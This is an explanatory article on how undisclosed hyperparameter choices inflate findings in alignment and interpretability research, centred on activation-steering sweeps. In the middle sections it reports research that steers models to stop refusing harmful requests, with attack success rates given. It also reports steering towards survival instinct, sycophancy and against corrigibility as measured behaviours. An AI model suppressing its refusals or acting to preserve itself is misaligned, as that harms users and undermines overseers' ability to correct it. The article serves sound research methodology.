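# Hyperparameter tuning as a hidden degree of freedom in alignment and interpretability results

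## Hyperparameters and the cost of choosing them after seeing results

A hyperparameter is a setting that the researcher chooses in a machine-learning experiment, not a value the model learns from data. Research on AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend, depends on many such settings. So does interpretability, which aims to explain what happens inside those systems. A paper usually gives one value for each setting. If the researcher tried many values, kept the one that produced the hoped-for result, and didn't report the search, readers will think the result is stronger or more general than it is.

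Suppose a researcher wants to make a language model less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to agree with whatever the user seems to believe. The model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. The researcher computes a steering vector, a direction to add to the activations to change the model's behaviour. The researcher must still choose the layer at which to add the vector and the steering coefficient, the number that scales the vector first. Theory doesn't determine either choice, so the researcher runs a sweep, repeating the experiment for every combination of 22 layers and five coefficients, or 110 runs. The researcher scores every run on the same 50 questions, each with one sycophantic and one non-sycophantic answer, and reports the best run in the paper. In that run, the model gives the non-sycophantic answer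 68% of the time.

A sweep of this size is ordinary. In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) made 110 steered runs for each behaviour, but they chose the layer and coefficient on one set of 50 questions and reported the score on 50 others. The imaginary researcher used the same questions for both. If the model had answered every question by coin flip, the best of the 110 runs would still have scored about 68%.

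Researchers choose settings using a validation set, also called a development set. They keep a separate test set out of every choice and use it only to report the result. In *AmbiSteer* (2026), a study of steering in models that handle both images and text, the researchers picked layers and coefficients on development sets and published the ranges they swept.

Other experiments in the field have their own settings. One is the learning rate, which controls the size of each update to a model's weights, the numbers adjusted in training. A probe is a small classifier that reads a property from a model's activations, such as whether a statement is true, and the researcher chooses which layer it reads. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set, and the researcher chooses roughly how many features to use.

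### Researcher degrees of freedom

Psychologists met this problem first. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, coined the phrase "researcher degrees of freedom" for the defensible choices open to a researcher in running and analysing a study: when to stop collecting data, which observations to drop, which measures to combine. To show how much damage such choices can do, they ran a real experiment and used it to support something impossible. Twenty undergraduates listened either to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or to a control song, and the Beatles listeners turned out to be nearly a year and a half younger, going by their dates of birth. The difference was statistically significant, with a p value of 0.040. (The p value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the song made none, and by convention anything under 0.05 counts as a finding.)

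Every statement in that account was true, but it left out several facts. The study had included 34 students and a third song, and the students had answered ten further questions. The team had checked for significance after roughly every ten participants. The result also depended on adjusting for the age of each student's father, and without that adjustment p was 0.33.

Simmons and colleagues then simulated 15,000 experiments with no true effect to measure how much each freedom raises the false positive rate above 5%. The rate rises to 9.5% when a researcher can choose between two related outcome measures or their average, 7.7% when they can add ten observations per group if the first test isn't significant, 11.7% when they can choose to control for gender, and 12.6% when they can choose to drop one of three conditions. When a researcher uses all four freedoms, the rate is 60.7%.

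"False-Positive Psychology" attributes choosing an analysis after seeing the results to ambiguity and hope, and says it doesn't require malice. In about 30 psychology articles, the cut-offs for a "too fast" reaction ranged from 100 to 300 milliseconds, and some articles used other kinds of rules. None of these was wrong. A researcher who has to choose among them and wants a result will tend to conclude, in good faith, that the right cut-off is the one that gives it.

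The same holds for experiments on AI, where there are more choices and trying them takes little work. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) lists degrees of freedom from the choice of model to the final analysis and points out that the options multiply across prompt, model, decoding method (how the model picks its next word), retries, parsing of the answers, and metric. Three options for each of those six would give 3⁶ = 729 versions of one experiment. A steering researcher can run another version by changing a number in a script, while a psychologist often has to recruit more people.

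Simmons and colleagues considered requiring stronger evidence from researchers who had tried more things, but rejected the idea for psychology because nobody can say how many degrees of freedom went into a given finding. The requirement is slightly more practical for a hyperparameter sweep, since the code can log how many settings ran, but the log won't include whatever the researcher tried by hand before the sweep.

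### The garden of forking paths

A researcher might object that none of this applies to a study with one analysis and no search. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argued that it can apply all the same. They wrote y for the data, T for a statistical test and φ for the choices that go into it, and they distinguished four procedures:

1. Only one test is possible, T(y).
2. The researcher fixes the choices in advance and runs T(y; φ).
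3. The researcher runs a single test, but would have run a different one on different data: T(y; φ(y)).
4. The researcher runs many tests and reports the best. This is "fishing".

Most researchers, they thought, do the third, believe they are doing the second, and take any criticism as an accusation of the fourth.

Even a single test can mislead if the researcher chooses it after seeing the data. Suppose a researcher has 50 questions about sycophancy, 25 on politics and 25 on science, and steers the model once, at one layer and one strength. The shift seems to be in politics, which makes sense because people have stronger opinions there for the model to flatter, so the researcher tests the political questions at the 5% level. A shift in science would have made sense too, and the researcher would have tested those questions instead. The half that looks better passes its test whenever either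 half would have, so the chance of a false positive is 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%, nearly double the stated rate, even though the researcher ran only one test and reported it honestly.

Tuning by eye works the same way. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) set weak, intermediate and strong coefficients for each model and layer by judging the overall quality of the steered outputs, and reported doing so. This is normal practice, and there is often no better way to start. It matters more when the outputs that guide the choice also count towards the result. Suppose someone tries 22 layers on the first 20 of 50 questions, picks the layer that looks best, and then does one full run at that layer on all 50. If every answer is a coin flip, the chosen layer will average about 14.2 right on the first 20 and 15 on the other 30. The full run will therefore average about 0.58, even though the true accuracy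 is 0.5 at every layer.

Gelman and Loken's cases come from psychology. Two papers in the same journal in the same year linked women's behaviour to the menstrual cycle. One counted days 6 to 14 as the fertile period, compared them with all other days, and found an effect on wearing red or pink across all the women. The other compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25, excluded the rest, and found that ovulation was associated with opposite political leanings in single and married women. Each team's choices followed from a theory, but either team could have made the other's choices and defended them just as well.

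Gelman and Loken answer the objection that it is unfair to fault people for analyses they never ran. They argue that a p value is a claim about what would have happened with other data, so anyone who reports one has to consider how they would have analyzed those data. They have more sympathy for the objection that a paper should report what its authors found and not only what they expected. They accept this, but say that the p value then no longer means what it seems to mean, and the finding is exploratory. Researchers can rule out choices that depend on the data by recording them before seeing the data, which is called preregistration.

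### What the best of many runs is worth

Return to the 50 two-choice questions and a method with no effect. Each answer is a coin flip, so the average score is 0.50 and its standard deviation is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 50) = 0.071. For one run, that is the whole story. For the best of N independent runs the average is about

$$0.50 + 0.071 \times m(N),$$

where m(N) is the average of the largest of N draws from a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). For 22 runs m is 1.91 and the best run averages about 0.63. For 110 runs m is 2.54 and the best averages 0.68. Test the winner on fresh questions and it averages 0.50.

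This gap between the best of many noisy results and its true value is selection bias. Finance has the same problem, because an analyst can try thousands of trading rules on past prices and show a client the best one. Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, devised a correction for it that takes account of the number of trials. An online tutorial, *Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (2018), gives the approximation behind the correction, which in the present notation is

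$$m(N) \approx (1-\gamma)\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\tfrac{1}{N}\right) + \gamma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\tfrac{1}{eN}\right).$$

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding z-score, e is about 2.718, and γ is Euler's constant, about 0.577. The formula gives 1.94 for 22 runs and 2.56 for 110, which are slightly high but close enough for a rough check.

The table gives the average best score of a method with no effect.

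| Questions | 1 setting | 5 settings | 22 settings | 110 settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| 200 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.54 |

Using four times as many questions halves the inflation. Trying five times as many settings, 110 instead of 22, raises it by only about a third. Most of the inflation comes from the first few settings tried, so testing even a handful of layers on 50 questions can inflate the result considerably.

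The effect on false positives is worse. A single coin-flip run has about a 3% chance of getting 32 or more of 50 questions right, a score that would pass for a significant result. The chance that at least one run scores that high is 52% among 22 such runs and 97% among 110.

These calculations assume independent runs, but runs in a real sweep are correlated. Adjacent layers hold similar activations, so a vector at layer 15 will mostly change the same answers as one at layer 14. If every pair of runs has correlation ρ, the excess over 0.50 is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.8, the best of 110 runs averages 0.58, about the same as the best of five independent runs. With ρ = 1, the runs are identical and there is no inflation. *The Value of Context* (2024), a paper on human and algorithmic evaluators, proves more generally that averages sharing some of their items have an expected maximum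 no higher than that of independent averages with the same individual distributions. The table therefore gives upper bounds for settings that have no effect, and the true figure for a given sweep depends on a correlation that papers rarely report.

Measurements from ordinary machine learning suggest that the ceiling can be a long way up. Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Winning by Peeking*, audited a program of their own that searches for the best model for a dataset and had been choosing its winner on the test set. The usual bound, σ√(2 ln K) for K candidates whose scores each have standard error σ, predicted an inflation of 1.30 percentage points of accuracy. They measured 0.27. On two thirds of the datasets there was no inflation at all, because the model that won on validation data was also the one that won on the test data. (Part of the shortfall is a matter of definition, as they note, since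 they measured the excess over an already well-chosen model and the bound measures the excess over an average one.)

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 models to measure the effect of this practice, which textbooks warn against. With 30 settings per search, tuning on the test set added 0.08 to 0.18 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard image benchmark, and 1.0 to 1.6 points on a much smaller paraphrase-detection task. For most models, this gain was smaller than the variation from rerunning the whole procedure on a new split of the data. Fregonara et al. conclude that the danger is real but mild, and that researchers should feel free to admit to the practice.

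That conclusion is reassuring for image classifiers, but less so for an alignment experiment with 50 prompts. In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) measured how the bias changes with the amount of data, using AUC, a score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Reporting the best of several random seeds (the arbitrary numbers that fix the randomness in training) inflated AUC by 0.137 on 50 rows of data, 0.059 on 2,000 and 0.005 on 10,000. Roth studied tabular data and leaves open whether the figures carry over to text, but the bias surely shrinks with more data there too.

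### Selection bias and narrowness

On the same data, Roth also compared the model configuration that scored best on the test set with one picked at random. The best configuration's advantage was 0.115 on 50 rows and still 0.039 on 10,000 rows, where luck with seeds had almost disappeared. More data did not remove the advantage because some configurations really were better than others, and choosing on the test set found them.

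The best result in a sweep can mislead in two ways, which need different remedies. One is selection bias, which makes the winning setting's score too high and can be corrected by retesting that setting on a fresh test set. The other is narrowness, where the score is accurate but holds for only a few settings. For example, a steering vector might raise the score to 0.80 at layer 14 and leave it at 0.50 at the other 21 layers. Layer 14 would score 0.80 again on fresh questions, but the claim "steering reduces sycophancy" would still rest on one layer out of 22. Retesting layer 14 can't reveal this, however many questions are used, because it produces no results for the other layers. A specification curve would reveal it by plotting the result at every reasonable setting.

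In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026), researchers tried to steer 67 behaviours and listed those that passed a validation test on each model. They warn that the list depends on the coefficient and the layer, and they do not treat it as a fixed division between behaviours that can and cannot be steered. Different settings may add some behaviours to the list or remove others.

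Research on circuits, the small sets of model components that researchers identify as producing some behaviour, provides a starker example. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied the analysis within defensible limits and reported a flip rate of 0.73 for circuit-level findings. The choice of metric mattered most, but standardising it removed only 0.14 of that rate, so agreeing on one metric would leave most of the problem. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) also describes circuit discovery as sensitive to hyperparameters. It recommends that researchers justify their settings and, ideally, show how the circuit changes with them. It also recommends resampling the input data and reporting how much the circuit varies. Resampling tests sensitivity to noise in the data, so it would miss a circuit that stays stable across samples but disappears under another reasonable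 setting.

*High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a survey by statisticians, notes that many interpretability findings rest on small sets of examples or on qualitative judgment, and warns that researchers may have cherry-picked examples or fitted their interpretations to particular inputs. When the original inputs are narrow, testing on new data helps only if the new data are of a different kind.

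### Four kinds of claim

Whether tuning does harm depends on what the researcher then claims, because the same sweep of 110 runs can support one claim well and another not at all.

An existence claim states that an effect occurs at some setting, for example that there is a layer and a coefficient at which this vector makes this model less sycophantic. Such a claim permits any amount of searching, because the search is how one finds the setting, but the chosen setting still needs to be tested on new questions. The best of 110 coin-flip runs scores about 34 out of 50 on average, while a single coin-flip run scores that high less than 1% of the time, so if the chosen setting scores 34 again on new questions, that is good evidence that the effect is real. Existence claims can matter a lot in safety research, where one setting at which a model does something dangerous may be all that anyone needs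 to know. An abstract overstates the result if it leaves out the setting and says that the vector reduces sycophancy, when the paper shows only that it can.

Selection bias distorts claims about how large or how common an effect is, even when the effect is real. Suppose the true score is 0.70 at every one of 22 layers. The best of 22 independent runs on 50 questions will average 0.82, so if chance is 0.50, a reader will overestimate the method's gain over chance by more than half. Tuning on a validation set and reporting on a test set corrects this for the tuned setting, and that may be the figure an engineer wants, since an engineer would tune too. But it does not measure the effect in general. To claim that steering typically works this well, or that a given share of models or behaviours respond to it, the researcher cannot choose settings based on the results and needs to report the spread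 over all reasonable settings.

A claim that one method does better than another requires equal tuning. The exact rule for choosing settings matters less, provided every method gets the same one. When Fregonara and colleagues tuned all their models on the test set, every score rose by a similar amount. The top model stayed the same on all five benchmarks, and the only models that swapped places were neighbours too close to tell apart. They tried only random search with modest budgets, so a more thorough search might change the rankings more. Unequal tuning had a larger effect in Zhang and Zhao's audit of a program that had appeared to beat two established competitors. It won on 59.4% of the datasets they re-ran, but unlike the competitors it had chosen its models on the test set, and it had run for a median of 120 seconds when the limit was 60. After they corrected both faults, it won on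 34.3%, and did not differ significantly from either competitor. Choosing on the test set explained only 4.8 points of the fall, and unequal computing time explained most of the rest. An alignment researcher who carefully separates validation from test data, but tunes the new method for a month and the baseline for an afternoon, has therefore guarded against only the smaller error.

An absence claim states that an effect does not occur, for example that a vector does not damage the model's other abilities or that a kind of training does not make the model unsafe. A researcher making such a claim has to search for the effect across settings, because a null result at one setting may only mean that the coefficient was too small. Simmons and colleagues remark about failed replications that null results have many possible causes and are never conclusive. The search has to cover the settings where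 the effect would most plausibly appear, with about as much effort as someone hoping to find it would make. Selection bias works against an absence claim, because picking the best of many runs makes an effect look larger, and this makes a failed search more convincing. If the best of 110 runs is no better than the best of 110 coin-flip runs, there was probably no large effect to find.

How large an effect a search could miss depends on the number of questions. Suppose one setting out of 110 has a true score of 0.65 and the rest are useless. On 50 questions, the highest score among the useless settings will average 0.68, so the real effect will go unnoticed. On 1,000 questions, that highest score will average only about 0.54, so the real effect will be easy to see. The temptation is also reversed, because someone who hopes to find nothing has no reason to search hard. They can get the result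 they want by ending the search at a low learning rate or a weak coefficient, even if they report every run.

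## Choosing the layer and strength of a steering vector

Steering has fewer settings than most experiments in this field, and the usual method fits in two short formulas. The researcher starts with pairs of examples. Both members of a pair share a prompt, but one ends in an answer that shows the behaviour and the other in an answer that doesn't. In one pair that Hundia and colleagues used, the model can take a quiz now for $1 or in a week for $2, and taking it now counts as the short-sighted answer. The researcher runs the model on both versions and records the activations at one layer, at the position of the answer. If a⁺ᵢ and a⁻ᵢ are the activations for pair i, and there are N pairs, the steering vector for that layer is the average difference:

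$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(a_i^{+}-a_i^{-}\right).$$

Researchers call this the difference-in-means vector. When the model later answers new questions, they add a multiple of it to the activations h at the same layer:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v.$$

A positive steering coefficient α pushes the model towards the behaviour, and a negative one pushes it away. With α = 1, adding the vector moves the average activation for the negative answers exactly to the average for the positive ones. With α = 10, it moves the activation ten times as far, probably well beyond any activation the model produces without steering.

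Papers scale v differently, so their coefficients can't be compared directly. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) scales every vector to length 1, so a coefficient of 3 adds a vector of length 3 regardless of how large the model's own activations are. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) scales its vectors so that a coefficient of 1 equals the gap between the two groups of examples.

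The same method of computing a steering vector captures different things at different layers. In multiple-choice pairs, the two versions differ only in the final letter, A or B. *AmbiSteer* examined the activations for such pairs at each layer of three models and found that in early layers they separate by letter. Between layers 12 and 16, separation by letter falls to chance, and the activations separate almost perfectly by whether the answer shows the behaviour. A vector from layer 5 would therefore have little to do with the behaviour. Steering at very late layers is also weak, probably because too few layers remain for the change to take effect. Herbster and colleagues tested all 80 layers of Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, and found weak effects at both ends. The best layers were around 26 for honesty and 29 for compassion.

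### When steering ruins the text

A small coefficient leaves the model's answers mostly unchanged, and a large one makes them incoherent. Hundia and colleagues asked a model whether it would mind a change that made it write in the style of a particular book. When steered towards accepting correction at layer 25 with a coefficient of 2, the model agreed in fluent English, but with a coefficient of 10 it kept repeating a single question. The language model that judged the answers gave the repetitive one 0 out of 2 for fluency, but still scored it +3 for willingness to accept correction, on a scale from −5 to 5. A sweep that used only the behaviour score would have counted this answer as a success.

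Most researchers therefore add a coherence filter, a rule that discards settings that degrade the text too much. Hundia and colleagues kept a combination of layer and coefficient only if more than 28 of 32 responses were at least passably fluent. *AmbiSteer* counts a response as degenerate if any run of four tokens occurs eight times or more, and rejects coefficients that make over 5% of responses degenerate. Herbster and colleagues had a judge model rate coherence from 0 to 100, and required at least 90% of the score the unsteered model gets when prompted to behave well. Siu and colleagues filtered on the model's next-token probabilities instead of its text. They measured how far steering shifts these probabilities on ordinary instructions, using KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and discarded any setting whose average was above 0.1.

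Researchers also have to choose the cut-off. Hundia and colleagues didn't test others, though they say most combinations had either very few bad responses or a large majority of them, so nearby cut-offs would reject nearly the same combinations. The cut-off mattered more in Herbster and colleagues' experiments. Their well-prompted model scored 95 for coherence without steering, and they set the cut-off at 90% of that score, or 85.5. The best honesty settings for their three steering methods scored 87, 89 and 89. If they had required 95% of the unsteered score, which is just as defensible, the cut-off would have been about 90 and all three settings would have failed.

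Siu and colleagues ran their experiments both with and without the filter. In one task, they tried to stop models from refusing harmful requests and measured the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful prompts that the model answers unsafely. One method, PCA, adds the direction along which the example activations vary most. On Llama-3.1-8B, it reached an attack success rate of 7% on the validation prompts with the filter and 52% without it. A related method, LAT, reached 1% with the filter and 58% without it. On Gemma-2-2B, one of the strongest methods reached 72% without the filter but has no filtered result, because no layer passed.

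Removing the filter produced these gains, but on tasks such as this one it often more than doubled the unintended changes in the model's other behaviours. Anyone who wants to deploy a steered model therefore needs the filtered figures. The unfiltered ones are probably more useful for judging what an attacker could do to a model, since an attacker may not mind the side effects.

### Choosing the layer from training data

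Hundia and colleagues asked whether a researcher could find a good layer without running the whole sweep. They tested three models with eight or nine billion parameters (Google's Gemma 2, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5) on five behaviours: sycophancy, short-sightedness about rewards, hallucination (making things up), survival instinct, and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction or shutdown). Besides the 50 validation and 50 test questions, they had 300 training examples for each behaviour. They built a vector at each layer from 10 to 31 and tried coefficients of 1, 2, 3, 5 and 10, for a total of 1,650 steered runs across all models and behaviours. They always steered towards the behaviour, so a higher score means, for example, a more sycophantic model.

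Their shortcut uses a separability index, d′, which measures how cleanly a layer separates the two groups of training examples. Picture a line through the average activation of each group. Mark the negative average as −1 and the positive average as +1, and read off where each example falls:

$$\kappa_a = \frac{2\,(a-\mu)\cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert^{2}},$$

where μ is the midpoint between the two averages. The index is the distance between the groups divided by their typical spread:

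$$d' = \frac{\left|\operatorname{mean}(\kappa^{+})-\operatorname{mean}(\kappa^{-})\right|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\operatorname{var}(\kappa^{+})+\operatorname{var}(\kappa^{-})\right)}}.$$

The numerator is always 2 because of how the line is marked, so d′ depends only on the spread. If the spread is 0.65, d′ is 2/0.65, or about 3.08. If both groups followed bell curves with that spread, a cut at the midpoint would put about 94% of the examples on the correct side. With a d′ of 2, it would be 84%.

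The calculation uses only the activations the researcher already collected to build the vectors, so it needs no steered runs. It somewhat inflates the scores, since it tests each direction on the same examples that produced it. This probably matters little for ranking the layers, because it inflates the scores of all of them.

Hundia and colleagues ranked the layers by d′ and then steered only at the top layer, which takes five runs, or at the top three, which takes 15. They couldn't also use the training data to choose the coefficient, because d′ describes the unsteered model's activations and doesn't measure how much steering the model can tolerate. They therefore still used the validation questions to choose the coefficient and, in the three-layer version, the layer.

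Each cell in the table shows the test score without steering, then the scores for the top layer, the top three layers and the full sweep.

| Behaviour | Gemma 2 | Llama 3.1 | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sightedness | 0.24 → 0.98, 0.98, 0.98 | 0.68 → 0.86, 0.92, 1.00 | 0.34 → 0.90, 0.90, 0.92 |
| Corrigibility | 0.44 → 0.84, 0.84, 0.92 | 0.86 → 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.32 → 0.78, 0.84, 0.90 |
| Hallucination | 0.32 → 0.72, 0.76, 0.96 | 0.36 → 0.48, 0.66, 0.80 | 0.28 → 0.48, 0.66, 0.66 |
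| Survival instinct | 0.68 → 0.80, 0.80, 0.84 | 0.46 → 0.78, 0.78, 0.78 | 0.48 → 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 |
| Sycophancy | 0.54 → 0.76, 0.78, 0.78 | 0.86 → 0.82, 0.82, 0.88 | 0.62 → 0.74, 0.74, 0.74 |

Hundia and colleagues calculated how much of the full sweep's gain each shortcut recovers. For corrigibility in Gemma, the full sweep gained 0.48 and the top layer gained 0.40, or 83%. The median for the top layer over all 15 combinations of model and behaviour is also 83%. For the top three layers, the median is 97%.

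Some cases were weaker than the medians suggest. For hallucination, the top layer recovered 63% of the gain in Gemma, 53% in Qwen and only 27% in Llama. For sycophancy in Llama, steering at the top layer made the model slightly less sycophantic than no steering at all, though the full sweep had gained only one question there. A high d′ does not guarantee that the ranking will work. Hallucination had a d′ of 5 to 6 at its best layer, while survival instinct never reached 2. Yet the top layer for survival instinct recovered 75% of the gain in Gemma and all of it in the other two models.

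With 50 test questions, each question is worth 0.02. The median gap between the top layer and the full sweep is 0.04, or two questions, and for the top three layers it is one question. For a single model and behaviour, a gap that small can't be distinguished from chance. If two equally good settings disagree on two questions, there is an even chance that both questions will favour the same setting. The pattern across all 15 combinations is harder to attribute to chance, because the full sweep beat the top layer in ten and lost in none. The top layer usually falls only slightly short, but a few large shortfalls, such as 0.32 for hallucination in Llama, raise the average gap to 0.08, twice the median.

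The main attraction of ranking layers by d′ is that it reduces computing time, by 95% if only the top layer is tried and by 86% if the top three are. It also limits selection bias. A researcher who has committed to the layer with the highest d′ can't switch to layer 14 because it gave the nicest result, and chooses among only five coefficients instead of 110 combinations of layer and coefficient. The researcher still has to decide how many top layers to try and which layers to rank. Hundia and colleagues ranked only layers 10 to 31 because earlier studies had found weak effects outside the middle layers.

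### From multiple choice to free text

Free text has no obvious place to record activations, unlike a multiple-choice test, where the whole answer is one letter. Hundia and colleagues tried three options from earlier papers: the average over all tokens of the response, the last token of the response, and the last token of the prompt. For the third option, they put an instruction before each prompt that told the model to show the behaviour or its opposite. They used 32 validation and 32 test prompts for each behaviour, and the judge model scored the responses.

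| Where the activations come from | Median gain recovered, top layer | Median gain recovered, top three layers |
|---|---|---|
| All response tokens, averaged | 89% | 100% |
| Last token of the prompt | 80% | 99% |
| Last token of the response | 33% | 90% |

Token position is thus a third setting, and it can reverse a conclusion. The full sweep raised Qwen's survival instinct score only from 0.39 to 0.45 (on a scale from 0 to 1) with averaged response tokens, but from 0.41 to 0.99 with the last token of the prompt. A researcher who used only averaged tokens could have tried and reported all 110 combinations and still wrongly concluded that steering does not work on this behaviour in this model.

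Researchers can't make this choice from the index alone. Vectors from the last token of the prompt had the highest d′ values, peaking between 15.6 and 29.3, while vectors averaged over response tokens never exceeded 6.9. Yet the layer with the highest d′ was a more reliable choice with the averaged tokens. The high values for the prompt token probably reflect how easily a model distinguishes two opposite instructions. For the last token of the response, d′ ranked the layers incorrectly in Qwen. For three behaviours, d′ was highest at layers between 24 and 30, but steering worked best at layers between 14 and 18.

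### How other studies chose their settings

Other researchers use rules that leave more to the results of the sweep.

| Study | Layers tried | Coefficients tried | Rule for the layer | Data behind the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hundia and colleagues | 10 to 31 | 1, 2, 3, 5, 10 | Highest d′, or best of the top three | Training, then validation |
| Siu and colleagues | Every second layer from 25% to 80% of the depth | Whole numbers from −3 to 3 | Best score, separately for each method, model and task | Validation |
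| *AmbiSteer* | All | Eight strengths in each direction | Largest average effect over three models and two datasets | Development |
| Herbster and colleagues | All | Five to seven per method | Best score that passes the filter | Apparently the test prompts |

Siu and colleagues compared five steering methods on several safety tasks. The selected layer was rarely the same across methods. For the task of stopping Llama-3.1-8B from making unsupported factual claims, the selected layers were 8, 10, 14, 16 and 24, which span the whole range searched.

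Some of this disagreement may be noise. On the same task in Qwen-2.5-7B, the benchmark's version of the difference-in-means vector did best at layer 21 with a coefficient of +2. Without the KL filter, it did best at layer 9 with a coefficient of −3. The second setting uses a much earlier layer and pushes in the opposite direction, yet the two scores differ by one question in 200, so the "best" layer for the behaviour means very little.

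*AmbiSteer* leaves the least room for choosing a layer that did well by chance. It steers models to ask for clarification or list the possible answers when a question about an image is ambiguous. The researchers chose layers 20 to 24 for all three models and both datasets together, and found that either dataset alone would have led to the same choice. But they compared layers only at coefficients of +1 and −1, so they could have missed a layer that works best at 3. They also chose the layers using vectors from multiple-choice pairs, then reused those layers for vectors built from free text. The multiple-choice vectors were more consistently effective, which may be partly because the layers were chosen for them.

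Herbster and colleagues are the exception on data. They describe training and test scenarios but no development set, and appear to have scored the sweep on the test scenarios. Their scores on those scenarios therefore include some selection bias, but it can't explain much of the effect. A prompt telling Llama-3.3-70B to be deceptive lowered its honesty score to 24 out of 100, and steering raised it to between 62 and 77, depending on the method, with margins of about 3 points. They also ran the retest that an existence claim needs, reusing the chosen settings on tests that had played no part in the choice. On MASK, an established honesty benchmark, their two new methods raised the model's score from 53.6% to 81.2% and 75.5%.

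The effect is narrower than it appears from those figures. In the best settings, Herbster and colleagues steered every token, including those in the prompt. When they steered only the tokens that the model writes, the best honesty scores in their own scenarios were between 38 and 42. They report both versions, so readers can see how much the choice matters.

### Best values at the edge of the range

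Herbster and colleagues tried coefficients from 1 to 4 for one of their new methods and from 0 to 36 for the other. The best settings for honesty were 4 and 36, the largest values tried, so the sweeps may have stopped too early. Larger coefficients might have raised the scores further, or they might have failed the coherence filter. The first method scored 62 for honesty and the second scored 77, but part of that difference may come from where each range ended. Extending each range until the score falls, or until the filter rejects everything, would resolve this with a few more runs.

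In Siu and colleagues' benchmark, the chosen coefficient was also often the strongest available, 3 or −3. Three of their methods need a coefficient, which gives 45 choices across three main models and five tasks. Of these, 21 were 3 or −3, while picking at random from the six non-zero values would give about 15. On the task of stopping models from contradicting or going beyond a text they had just read, seven of the nine choices were 3 or −3.

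A value at the edge of the range can mean that the effect was still growing, or that no value in the range had any effect. PCA reached its 52% attack success rate on Llama without the filter at a coefficient of 3, and a larger one might have raised the rate further. On Gemma-2-2B, all three methods ended up at 3 or −3 on the refusal task, with attack success rates of about 2%, so low that one or two prompts determine which coefficient is chosen. Since every vector in this benchmark has length 1, a coefficient of 3 may be too small to change the model's behavior.

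This affects one of the benchmark's main comparisons. On the refusal task, the two methods that did best delete a direction from the activations instead of adding one. Deletion has no coefficient, so the short range doesn't limit it. The methods that add a direction had to succeed with coefficients between −3 and 3, and usually had to pass the filter too. Deletion may well be the better way to remove refusals, but the benchmark doesn't show how much of its lead would remain with a wider range.

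The best value can also be the weakest one tried, which suggests that an even weaker one might have worked better. *AmbiSteer* lists 72 chosen coefficients. Ten are at either end of their range, fewer than the 18 expected from random picking, so most of the ranges seem to have been wide enough. But eight of the ten are at the weak end, and seven of those eight belong to one model, Qwen3-VL. In one case every negative coefficient failed the 5% filter, so the researchers used the weakest, which made 6.3% of the responses degenerate. The range for Qwen3-VL should have included weaker coefficients.

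### Steering compared with prompting

The obvious alternative to steering a model is prompting it to behave differently. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting and fine-tuning (further training of the model) with a range of steering methods, including difference-in-means vectors and features from sparse autoencoders. The task was to work a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into answers to ordinary instructions. The comparison used two sizes of Gemma 2, two layers in each, and 500 concepts per layer.

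The steering strength was chosen separately for each concept. The model answered ten instructions at every strength. Five were used to choose the strength, and the other five to compute the final score. A judge model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 on three things: how well it included the concept, how well it followed the instruction, and how fluent it was. An answer's score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so one low rating reduces it more than it would reduce an ordinary average. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3/(1/2 + 1/2 + 1/1) = 1.5, and a single 0 makes the whole score 0. Like a coherence filter, this penalizes incoherent answers, but it needs no cut-off. It does assume that the three ratings matter equally.

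Prompting performed best, followed by fine-tuning. The only steering method competitive with these was a new one that Wu and colleagues introduced. Sparse autoencoders did worse than the simple difference-in-means vector.

The way Wu and colleagues tuned the strength doesn't seem to have favoured prompting unfairly. They chose it on only five instructions, but the score comes from the other five, so it has no selection bias. Choosing on so little data will sometimes pick a poor strength, which slightly lowers the steering methods' scores but doesn't affect prompting, since a prompt has no coefficient. A loss this small is unlikely to explain a clear lead. Because the other methods could learn from labelled examples, Wu and colleagues also ran a version of the sparse autoencoders that used the same examples to pick the best feature for each concept.

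But they didn't tune the layer. They used layers 10 and 20 in the smaller model and layers 20 and 31 in the larger one for every concept. This treats the steering methods equally, because all of them worked at the same layers, but it is a less fair test of whether steering at its best can match prompting. Herbster and colleagues make this objection, and attribute much of the gap between steering and prompting to the choice of layer and the quality of the examples used to make the steering vectors.

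Hundia and colleagues provide some support for the point about examples. They first built their free-text pairs with AxBench's procedure, in which another model edits an ordinary response until it shows the concept. This works for the Golden Gate Bridge, which an ordinary response is unlikely to mention. It works badly for sycophancy or hallucination, because the ordinary response may already be sycophantic or wrong, in which case the two responses barely differ. They got better vectors by instructing the model to show the behaviour in one response and its opposite in the other. However, most of AxBench's concepts can be inserted into an ordinary response, so this problem does less to explain AxBench's own results.

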